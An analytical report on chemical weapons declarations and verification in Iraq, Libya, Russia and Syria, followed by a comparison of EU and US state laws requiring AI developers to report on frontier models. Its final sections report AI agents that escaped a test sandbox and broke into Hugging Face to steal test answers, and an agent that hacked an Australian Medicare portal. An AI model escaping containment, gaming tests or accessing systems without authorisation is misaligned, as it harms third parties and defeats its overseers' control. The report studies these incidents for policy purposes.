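### Iraq's missing weapons, 2002–2003

The inspectors did not know that most of the chemical weapons they were still looking for were already gone. Iraq had held back some of its arsenal because it expected the inspections to be short and ineffective. After a particularly intrusive search in late June 1991, it secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. The search had therefore achieved more than the inspectors knew. But because Iraq destroyed the weapons without witnesses, it also lost the best evidence that it no longer had them.

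After 1995 the inspectors demanded more proof. A stricter test catches more cheats, but it also fails more honest governments. Suppose inspectors ask the same 1,000 governments for production records and private interviews. Some honest governments have lost their files, so only 80% of them satisfy the inspectors, compared with 20% of cheats. The chance that a government has a hidden stock would fall from 30% to about 10% if it passed and rise to 63% if it failed. But 140 of the 380 governments that failed would have nothing hidden.

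In 2002 Iraq was in much the same position as those 140. It was hardly an honest government, but it was telling the truth about having no chemical stockpile, and it could not prove this. Several large gaps remained in its material balance:

- In 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. An Iraqi official took the document back.
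- Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with sulfur mustard.
- Inspectors could not account for about 500 bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed, because of the condition of the remains.

The inspectors had good reason to take the 550 missing shells seriously, because they had found a dozen similar ones in which the mustard agent was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years. In March 2003, however, an Iraqi commission said the 550 were unaccounted for because the earlier totals had been approximations.

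Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after almost four years away. By mid-February they had carried out more than 400 unannounced inspections at over 300 sites. They found a few empty chemical munitions and a laboratory quantity of a mustard precursor. Blix told the Security Council that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". He warned against jumping to the conclusion that they existed, but did not rule it out.

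US intelligence agencies had already drawn a firmer conclusion in October 2002, when they reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical weapons, probably between 100 and 500 tonnes, and had resumed production. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, traces the estimate largely to gaps in Iraq's accounts and guesses about what Iraq could make. The 100-tonne figure came from a 1999 estimate also based on accounting gaps.

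The evidence for renewed production was mainly satellite imagery. Analysts saw a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s, and saw it more often from March 2002. But the United States had begun taking many more pictures of suspect sites that month, which may partly explain the increase in sightings. After the war, analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the trucks were doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

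By Bayes' rule, the pictures were weak evidence. If an army uses tanker trucks for water and firefighting as well as chemical weapons, a picture of a tanker is little help in telling what it is being used for. Blix had made a similar point about satellite images that the United States presented in February 2003, saying that the movement of munitions they showed "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

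Analysts often treated evidence against hidden weapons as evidence of good concealment. By that reasoning, 300 empty warehouses were no more reassuring than one, because a clever cheat would show inspectors empty warehouses too. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had shifted the burden of proof and built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

Analysts also counted some evidence more than once. Reports of mobile biological weapons factories made them more confident that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons too. Those reports came almost entirely from one informant, codenamed "Curveball", who had made his story up.

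After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since (CIA, 2004). It found only a few old chemical munitions. It could not examine all of Iraq's conventional munitions, so it inspected the places where chemical weapons were most likely to be.

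The searchers could not be completely certain that Iraq had none of the weapons the Bush administration had used to justify the invasion, even with an army in control of the country. Charles Duelfer, who presented the findings to the US Senate, said he could not definitively answer every question about retained stocks but judged that none existed, RFE/RL reported.

Blix repeated his warning about unaccounted-for weapons to the Security Council in June 2003. According to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he added that without better evidence other governments could not be confident that Iraq's programmes had ended. Both statements were right, because the inspectors had too little evidence either to clear Iraq or to conclude that it had the weapons.

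### Libya's undeclared mustard

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past weapons programmes and invited inspectors in. Those inspections went smoothly, and the inspectors accepted both countries' declarations, which turned out to be a mistake in Libya's case.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 under Muammar Qaddafi and declared sulfur mustard and precursors. By February 2011 it had destroyed 54% of the mustard and about 40% of the precursors, and then its destruction plant broke down. Rebels overthrew Qaddafi that year. Inspectors returned in November and found the rest of the declared stockpile still in place (OPCW, 2011).

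That same month, the new government declared other chemical weapons that Qaddafi had left out. OPCW (2012) reported that inspectors had verified additional sulfur mustard in January. At Libya's request, the inspectors also examined some munitions, mainly artillery shells, and determined that these were chemical weapons Libya had to declare.

An OPCW spokesman told CBS News that the undeclared chemicals amounted to "a fraction" of what Qaddafi had disclosed, and that the shells were empty. Two years later, OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) referred to artillery projectiles and aerial bombs filled with mustard. Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) reported that the final batch consisted of 517 projectiles, eight bombs and 45 bomb components, many of them previously undeclared. Neither account explains the difference.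 Libya may have found filled shells later, or the spokesman may have been describing only some of them.

Libya's leader, Qaddafi, volunteered to disarm, admitted inspectors and destroyed more than half of his declared mustard agent, which would reasonably have lowered suspicion. But he had kept some weapons undeclared, and the OPCW did not discover them in seven years of monitoring the declared ones.

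### Russia and Novichok

Russia declared the largest chemical stockpile of any country, and on 27 September 2017 Üzümcü marked the completion of its destruction. OPCW (2017) described the total of 39,967 tonnes as the chemical weapons "possessed by the Russian Federation", which was more than inspectors could have known. Üzümcü's deputy, Rao (2017), was more careful that day and referred to the stockpiles "declared by" Russia in *Ceremony marking the closure of Kizner Chemical Weapons Destruction Facility*. Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, claimed that Russia had disposed of "all of its stockpiles" (DW, *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons*, 2017).

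The Salisbury poisoning took place less than six months later. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet and Russian scientists developed between 1971 and 1993. Britain blamed the Russian state. Russia denied any involvement and said it had never had a Novichok programme.

Russia's denial of the programme is hard to believe. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute that developed the agents, made the research public in the early 1990s, and Russia prosecuted him for disclosing state secrets. But a past programme does not prove who made the Novichok used in Salisbury. Mirzayanov later published the formulas, so another country could in principle have made it, as Russia suggested.

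If Britain is right, Russia may have left Novichok out of its declaration or made a new batch after joining the Convention. Counting the declared weapons would not have revealed it in either case. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, and even a kilogram would be one forty-millionth of Russia's declared stockpile, too little for a material balance to detect.

### Telling concealment from poor records

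A warning sign is useful only if governments that are hiding weapons show it much more often than governments that merely keep bad records. The signs that inspectors relied on in these countries had very mixed results:

| Sign | Syria | Iraq | Libya | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence contradicts a specific claim | Worked well | Exposed past lies, but was a poor guide to stocks in 2003 | No known warning before 2011 | Novichok showed that someone had the agent, but not who |
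| The government admits things only after inspectors find them | Worked well | Worked well up to 1995, but misled analysts afterwards | No known warning | Little public evidence |
| Records are missing or totals do not balance | Right that Syria was hiding weapons, but the amount is still unknown | False alarm in 2002 | No known warning | Could not detect so small an amount |
| The government restricts access | Worked well | Worked in the 1990s; analysts gave too little weight to the better access of 2002–2003 | Misleading, because Libya cooperated | Of little use, because Russia let inspectors verify the destruction |
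| Insiders describe the programme | Little help until Assad fell | Documents released after Kamal's defection were valuable; Curveball lied | The new government revealed the weapons | Mirzayanov revealed the programme |

Missing records are the weakest sign of concealment, because honest governments lose files too, especially in wartime. A claim that records are missing becomes more suspicious when the government turns out to have them. Iraq repeatedly told UNSCOM that documents no longer existed, but inspectors later found some of them and Iraq produced others itself.

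Physical evidence is stronger, particularly when the government's explanation keeps changing. Poor records might explain why Syria could not say how much sarin it had made, but not why its officials kept changing their story about the traces at al-Sayed.

A government with poor records can offer other evidence, such as witnesses. In February 2003 Iraq gave the inspectors the names of 83 people who it said had helped destroy chemical weapons in 1991. Blix welcomed the list because his experts doubted they could measure chemicals poured into the ground years earlier. Private interviews might have filled some of the gaps, but most of the Iraqis the inspectors asked would not talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

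Proving that a government lied does not prove that it has weapons now. In 1998 laboratories found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, although Iraq denied ever having put VX into weapons. The warheads dated from before 1991, as did the bombs and shells missing from Iraq's accounts, but analysts took the traces as support for the view that Iraq was still hiding a chemical weapons programme.

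The age of the evidence was the clearest difference between Iraq and Syria. Inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had made chemical weapons between 1998 and 2002. In Syria, investigators had traced sarin attacks in 2017 to the government, which had declared its arsenal more than three years before the attacks, so lost paperwork from an old programme could not explain them.

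## Whether the 2013 agreement was worth having

The sarin attacks of 2017 showed that the September 2013 agreement had not rid Syria of chemical weapons. The agreement may still have been better than any available alternative, and American officials, scholars and Syrians have argued about this ever since.

The argument goes back to August 2012, when Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" that would change his calculations about intervening. After the Ghouta attack he prepared strikes, asked Congress to approve them and then accepted Russia's offer instead. Leon Panetta, his former defence secretary, said this sent "a mixed message" to the world, according to The Century Foundation. Donald Trump called the episode "a disaster", and Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage" (Zakaria, in *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*). Derek Chollet,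 a former assistant secretary of defence, called the agreement an "ugly win" that "made us all safer". *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, a journal article, is more reserved, describing a "partial success" in getting Syria to give up much of its stockpile.

Some of these people are arguing about different things. Panetta mainly objects that Obama made a threat and didn't carry it out, while Chollet is defending the removal of the weapons. Someone could consistently think that Obama should never have drawn the red line but was right to take the Russian offer once he had.

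### The case for the agreement

The main argument for the agreement is that it led to the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. How much that achieved depends on how much Syria kept, which nobody knows. The Secretariat could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and precursors. If the figure was 500 tonnes and Syria still had all of it in 2013, the agreement removed 1,300 of 1,800 tonnes, or about 72%. The real share was probably higher, because Syria must have used or dumped some of the missing material. But any estimate is provisional. According to Flatoff, France warned the Security Council in June 2026 that inspectors were "only just beginning to reveal" the hidden programme.

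Kerry defended the agreement to The Atlantic in 2016, saying that rejecting the offer would have left large stockpiles with a weakened government, from which Islamic State could have taken them. The fear was realistic, because Islamic State seized large parts of Syria in 2014 and the last of the declared chemicals did not leave the country until that June. Islamic State carried out attacks with sulfur mustard, but it never had hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent precursors.

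The same argument applies even more strongly to December 2024, when Assad's army collapsed and left its depots unguarded. Those depots would have been far more dangerous if they had still held the 2013 stockpile.

The agreement also had benefits that few people considered in 2013. Inspectors got into the country and kept samples of Syria's sarin precursor, which chemists later used to link the government to sarin attacks. Syria was also still a member of the Convention when Assad fell, so his successors inherited a duty to declare and destroy whatever he had hidden. Without the agreement, they might well have joined the Convention on their own, but inspectors would then have started in 2025 without reference samples or a decade of contradictory Syrian statements to check against the archives.

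### The case against it

Many Syrian opponents of Assad wanted the strikes. *Syrian Views on Obama's Red Line* (2020), an essay that draws on their published statements and on interviews with more than 400 displaced Syrians, argues that they saw even limited strikes as a chance to change the course of the war. The veteran activist Michel Kilo said the threat alone had set off a wave of defections. Some senior figures in the government secretly told France they wanted to defect. The essay focuses on people who favoured intervention and acknowledges that not all of Assad's opponents did.

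The pressure on Syria eased once Obama called off the strikes, but it is unclear how much of it he could have kept up. The British parliament had voted against taking part, a Reuters poll found 60% of Americans opposed to a strike and 9% in favour, and the White House was heading for defeat in the House of Representatives. Obama gave up a threat that he might soon have been unable to carry out. The agreement also did not rule out force permanently, since the United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018.

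A second complaint is that the agreement made Assad a partner. Inspectors needed his army to guard and move the chemicals, so governments that wanted him gone had a reason to keep him in place until the work was finished. The Washington Institute called him "indispensable" to the deal. In January 2014, US intelligence agencies reported that giving up the weapons "adds legitimacy" to his government, according to The Hill's *Obama's Syria deal good for Assad*. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress days later that the agreement had left Assad in a "strengthened position", though Reuters' *Chemical weapons deal strengthened Assad* (2014) notes that he did not explain why.

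The human rights activist Razan Zeitouneh made the moral version of this argument. She wrote that other governments had forced Assad to dismantle his chemical weapons but not to lift a siege in which children were starving. She thought they could have done so but lacked the interest.

Her criticism of Western priorities is hard to rebut, but it is less clear that the agreement kept Assad in power. A former White House adviser interviewed for *Critical Junctures in United States Policy toward Syria* (Yacoubian 2017) recalled that Assad "nearly fell" in 2015, well after the chemicals had left, and that he then called in Iran and Russia. If so, their troops and aircraft did more to save him than his standing as a partner in disarmament. The Washington Institute also raises the possibility, which nobody has shown to be true, that Obama's retreat encouraged Russia to intervene. That would make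 the agreement indirectly responsible for Assad's survival.

Making Assad a partner may also have been unavoidable. Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, reviews a book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf, who argue that threats work better when the target believes giving in will bring safety. In their account, Assad surrendered his stockpile because Russia's backing made him confident he could do so and stay in power. He would have had little reason to accept an agreement that threatened his rule.

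The last objection is that Assad went on gassing people. He had chlorine, which the agreement could not take away, and he kept some means of making and delivering sarin. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud". He writes that the finds of May 2026 included more than 70 rockets and bombs, sarin precursors, mixing equipment and hexamine, which is more detail than the OPCW gave in its report that month.

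### Counting the attacks

Investigators with an international mandate have named the attacker in only thirteen cases, too few to reveal a trend. Other organisations have tried to count every attack:

| | Attacks counted | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a German think tank | 336 by January 2019 | 498 reports from international investigators, medical groups, rescuers, media and others |
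| Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) | 222 by November 2024 | Its own database, with interviews of survivors, doctors, rescuers and witnesses |
| Human Rights Watch | 85 by April 2018 | Seven sources, including UN and OPCW investigations |

Counts of chemical attacks in Syria differ largely because they use different standards of evidence. *Nowhere to Hide*, GPPi's study (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019), accepted an attack at its lowest level of confidence if one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it. Human Rights Watch (2018) used fewer sources and, according to its data note, did not verify most of the attacks itself. The total also depends on what counts as one attack. In *Methodology*, Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) suggest counting munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of one another as a single incident. By then they had accepted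 349 of 519 reports.

GPPi also uses SNHR as one of its sources, so their agreement that the government was responsible for about 98% of attacks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. GPPi often attributed attacks to the government by matching the munitions to those in better-documented cases, which is reasonable for bombs dropped from helicopters, since only the government had helicopters.

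According to Schneider and Lütkefend, about 90% of the attacks came after Ghouta. That share is high partly because the later period was much longer, so it doesn't by itself show that the agreement made matters worse. Their list has 37 attacks in the ten months or so before Syria formally joined the Convention, or about four a month. The other 299 came over the next four and a half years, at between five and six a month.

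Even that increase may not be real. Before Ghouta, few Syrian medical workers knew how to recognise a chemical attack or preserve the evidence, and foreign donors paid for more training and equipment only afterwards. GPPi could not identify the chemical in 24 of the 37 early attacks.

SNHR's *Between Pain and Agony* (2024) divides government attacks by the dates of three Security Council resolutions, which makes it possible to work out a rate for each period:

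| Period | Government attacks | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to September 2013 (Resolution 2118) | 33 | 3.6 |
| September 2013 to March 2015 (Resolution 2209, on chlorine) | 69 | 4.0 |
| March to August 2015 (Resolution 2235, creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism) | 56 | 11 |
| August 2015 to November 2024 | 59 | 0.5 |

The rate barely changed after the agreement, then almost tripled in the spring of 2015. The best explanation for the jump is the war, as rebels were overrunning Idlib province at the time. Schneider and Lütkefend connect 58 chlorine attacks to that offensive. Only three hit areas that the two sides were fighting over. Most hit towns behind rebel lines, which suggests that the government was punishing civilians rather than defending its positions. The low rate in the last row is slightly misleading, because GPPi's list has no attacks between April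 2018 and its completion in January 2019. If all 59 attacks took place by April 2018, the rate until then was nearly two a month.

The counts show that the agreement failed to stop chemical attacks, but they can't show that it caused more of them. They also suggest a change in the weapons used. GPPi lists ten sarin attacks before Syria joined the Convention and one, at the lowest level of confidence, from then until the end of 2015. Chlorine, which does not appear on the list before April 2014, became the usual weapon, although some of the unidentified chemicals in earlier attacks may also have been chlorine.

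This change saved lives. Medical workers and rescuers counted 188 deaths from chlorine in the whole war, fewer than one per attack. With the roughly 100 deaths reported at Khan Shaykhun, the total for the years after Syria joined is about 290. Most estimates put the deaths in the Ghouta attack alone at more than 1,000. SNHR also recorded few deaths after Resolution 2118, about 88 in the first 139 attacks, according to Zaman al-Wasl.

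Sarin may have become rare because Assad had much less of it, or because he feared that using it would bring air strikes. Both reasons go back to the crisis of 2013, but only the first is a result of disarmament. The counts are consistent with either. The attacks of 2017 show that he still had some sarin, which suggests that fear was part of the reason he rarely used it.

The harm from chlorine also went beyond the deaths it caused. Medical workers treated more than 5,000 people injured by it, and the fear of gas affected many more. During the final assault on Eastern Ghouta in 2018, rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles and 19 chlorine attacks. Survivors told Schneider and Lütkefend that rumours of gas were everywhere. Douma surrendered the day after the gas attack of 7 April. Shelling and hunger had already brought the town close to surrender, but a member of its negotiating committee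 said that people feared another gas attack and expected no one to prevent it.

### What else could have been done in 2013

The obvious alternative was to go ahead with the strikes. Yacoubian describes a plan for five destroyers to fire Tomahawk missiles at more than 50 targets over 72 hours, with the aim of deterring further chemical attacks. According to The Century Foundation, the Pentagon estimated that air attacks could eliminate only 25–30% of the arsenal. By that estimate, the strikes would have left more than 900 tonnes of the stockpile Syria later declared in the hands of an angry government or whoever captured its depots. Even if Syria hid 500 tonnes, which is a pessimistic assumption, the agreement removed more than twice as large a share of the arsenal as air attacks could have.

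The case for strikes therefore depends on their effect on Assad. Yacoubian interviewed about 20 former officials and ten other experts, and concluded that limited strikes followed immediately by intensive diplomacy might have reduced the killing. But she called the hope of a turn towards peace talks a "hail Mary" play, because the strikes had to frighten Assad and his allies without provoking them to escalate. She also thought it essential to use the threat of force to get the stockpile removed. Her preferred alternative therefore includes something very like the 2013 agreement, but the United States would have had to obtain it from a government it had just bombed. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, thinks a strike could easily have had no effect on Assad's calculations.

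Many critics of the agreement underestimate how likely the United States was to do nothing without it. If the House had voted against the strikes, Obama could still have ordered them, but he would have had few allies and done himself great political damage. If he had backed down, the result would clearly have been worse than the agreement, because Assad would have kept the whole arsenal and Syria would have stayed outside the Convention.

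A third possibility was a tougher agreement. The United States could have asked for three things in particular:

- private interviews, with no Syrian officials in the room;
- a clear right for the Secretariat to choose undeclared sites for itself;
- an explicit statement that chlorine attacks would count as a breach.

None of these additions would have threatened Assad's hold on power, so Russia might have accepted them, though it had refused automatic military penalties. Private interviews would probably have been the most useful, because inspectors had no other good way to learn about sites that nobody had named. But governments never used their right to name undeclared sites, so they might not have used stronger powers either.

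Schneider and Lütkefend propose a later strike, in the spring of 2014, when the government began its chlorine campaign. They argue that a single salvo against its helicopters or munitions factories would have seriously damaged its ability to attack civilians. They point out that the strikes of 2017 and 2018 did not lead to a wider war, even though Russian forces were in Syria by then.

Strikes in response to chlorine attacks would have been compatible with the agreement if governments had waited until the last shipment of chemicals left Syria in June 2014. They would have kept the gains of disarmament and given Assad a reason to fear using chlorine. But the strikes would have lacked Security Council approval, and Syria might have expelled the inspectors, who still had production facilities to deal with. No international body had yet named the attacker, so governments would have had to rely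 on their own evidence. Even so, this seems a better option than either the strikes planned in 2013 or the investigation that governments chose.

The agreement was worth having compared with the alternatives. Strikes alone would have left most of the chemicals in place, and inaction would have left all of them. A tougher text would have been better, but the lack of one was not a reason to reject the agreement. Its biggest failure was that Assad learned he could use chlorine for years with little punishment.

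### Partial disarmament described as complete

Destroying the declared part of an arsenal is useful even if the owner hides the rest. A tonne of sarin precursor that a ship's crew neutralised in 2014 could not be used to kill anyone in 2017, even if Syria still had other stocks hidden in tunnels.

Telling people that disarmament is complete can do separate harm, because they may act on that claim. A hospital in Idlib that believed Syria's nerve agents were gone would have had less reason to keep antidotes. A government that had announced complete success would also have been embarrassed to ask for more inspections, though there is no direct evidence that this is why none asked.

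In February 2016, less than three years after the agreement, US intelligence chief James Clapper told Congress that Syria had not declared all the elements of its chemical weapons programme, as Business Insider's *The US intelligence chief just acknowledged a major failure* reported. Any later claim that the disarmament was complete contradicted his testimony.

The clearest damage was to the agreement's reputation. A 2016 critique from the Council on Foreign Relations set Chollet's phrase "massive success" beside a White House admission that Syria had repeatedly used chlorine on its own people. It quoted Fred Hof, a former US adviser on Syria, as saying the administration had not defended "a single Syrian civilian". Hof was judging American policy on the whole war, which a chemical disarmament agreement could never have ended, but officials had invited that comparison by claiming so much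 for the agreement. When sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun the following year, Kerry's claim that all the weapons were out made a real but partial achievement look like a fraud. Obama's more careful statement of August 2014 had avoided this problem.

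## What AI developers declare and who checks it

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governments submit the declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but companies submit these reports, and much of what they report concerns risks, which are harder to count than bombs. The authorities still have to work out whether a report is accurate and complete.

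All four laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model is likely to be.

### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, when a company offers them in the EU. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it.

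Two weeks can be a large part of a training run. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. The time it needs to reach the threshold is:

10^25 / (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 14.5 days

Developers plan large runs in advance, so they usually know they will cross the threshold long before they do. If the company started the two-week clock only when it crossed the threshold, the Commission might not hear about the model until a month after training began.

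After notifying the Commission, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained these powers in August 2026.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning.

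Whenever a developer releases such a model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

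In its analysis, the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore comply more easily if its framework promises less.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first state law to require independent safety audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits are yearly and required only for companies with revenue above $500 million.

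| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
| What they report | Models above the threshold, technical details, serious incidents | Safety framework, new models, critical safety incidents, risks from internal use | Similar, plus company details for a register | Similar, plus registration |
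| Who receives it | European Commission | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal use | The public; the Department of Financial Services for incidents | The public; the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law |
| Deadline for incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger, in the bill before signature |
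| Outside check | The Commission can demand documents and test models | None required | No audit required | Yearly independent audit of large developers |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation and New York's at $3 million for repeat violations. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under California's law. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as high.

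Publishing the reports is California's main advantage over the EU. The EU's similar disclosures go directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), while in California anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation, which the Midas Project could make only because the framework was public.

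### An attack that California did not count as an incident

The three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
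- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the first three require actual harm. An incident must meet several conditions to qualify under the fourth, which also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

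In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

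On 10 August a California official told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view. They thought the agents might have used deception, but doubted that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

They object that a company would often need to investigate to know whether a model had deceived it, and that the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services answered that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to exclude stolen laptops, but it doesn't work well for agents that escape a test and attack another company, especially when the report needs little more than a date and a short description.

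### The Medicare portal

A month before Hugging Face's announcement, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked Services Australia's portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

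Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs | OpenAI |
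| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public | Still only OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | The security team |
| 14–15 September | The agency tells its technology executives and confirms the weakness | Agency executives |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity offices and the AI Safety Institute | Central government |
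| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement in New York becomes public | Everyone |

The damage seems to have been slight. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying the agent had reached only "aggregated medical statistics" and no individual's records. But he called the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which acknowledged unauthorised access to several government websites.

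No reporting duty clearly applied to OpenAI. Australia's Cyber Security Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires reports of ransomware payments and treats other information sharing as voluntary. According to the government guidance *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents* (CISC), specified operators of critical infrastructure have a separate duty to report cyber incidents. That duty is of little use when the operator hasn't noticed the intruder, and Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI.

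The breach would not have met California's definition either, since it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. If it had, OpenAI would ordinarily have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets the state pass such reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the US government, but it does not mention foreign governments.

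A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send its email. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one, and New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Neither limit would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, which would take a law requiring companies to monitor their agents.

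The government was partly at fault for the nine days OpenAI's email took to reach the prime minister's office, but OpenAI had also sent it to an inbox for public tips. The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and poorly suited to an incident like this. A useful reporting law would therefore have to name a recipient who knows what to do with a report.

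### What else governments could ask for

None of these laws requires a company to list its chips or data centres. An order that US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 came closer. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests on the models. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, enough in theory to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

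No international agreement obliges states to declare AI facilities or training runs. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU Act is binding across 27 countries, but it puts the duty to notify on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings have turned from safety towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

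Governments that wanted fuller declarations could choose among five objects:

| Object | What a declaration would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing a company or country could do | What the chips are doing |
| Data centres | Where the chips are, and places to inspect | Who is using them and for what, unless customers are listed |
| Training runs | That a more powerful model is on its way | What the finished model can do |
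| Models | Test results, safeguards and known risks | Models that the company keeps to itself |
| Internal use | What unreleased models do inside the company, and who supervises them | Misbehaviour that the company hasn't noticed |

Chips and data centres are the most like Syria's depots, because inspectors can find and count them. But like chlorine, they have many ordinary uses, so inspectors can learn little about anyone's intentions from a list of them. Declaring a training run gives the earliest warning about a particular model, but a run is easier to conceal than chips or data centres, since a finished run may leave little behind except the model and the developer's own records.

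The most urgent gap is developers' internal use of their own models. The Medicare agent was not available to the public, and neither was one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will usually be the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so laws that concentrate on public release have the wrong focus.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Arnold and Llerena warn about this kind of rule in general. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring each company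 to follow a framework that explains how it assesses internal use, though the company writes that framework itself.

### What lawmakers and companies proposed in 2026

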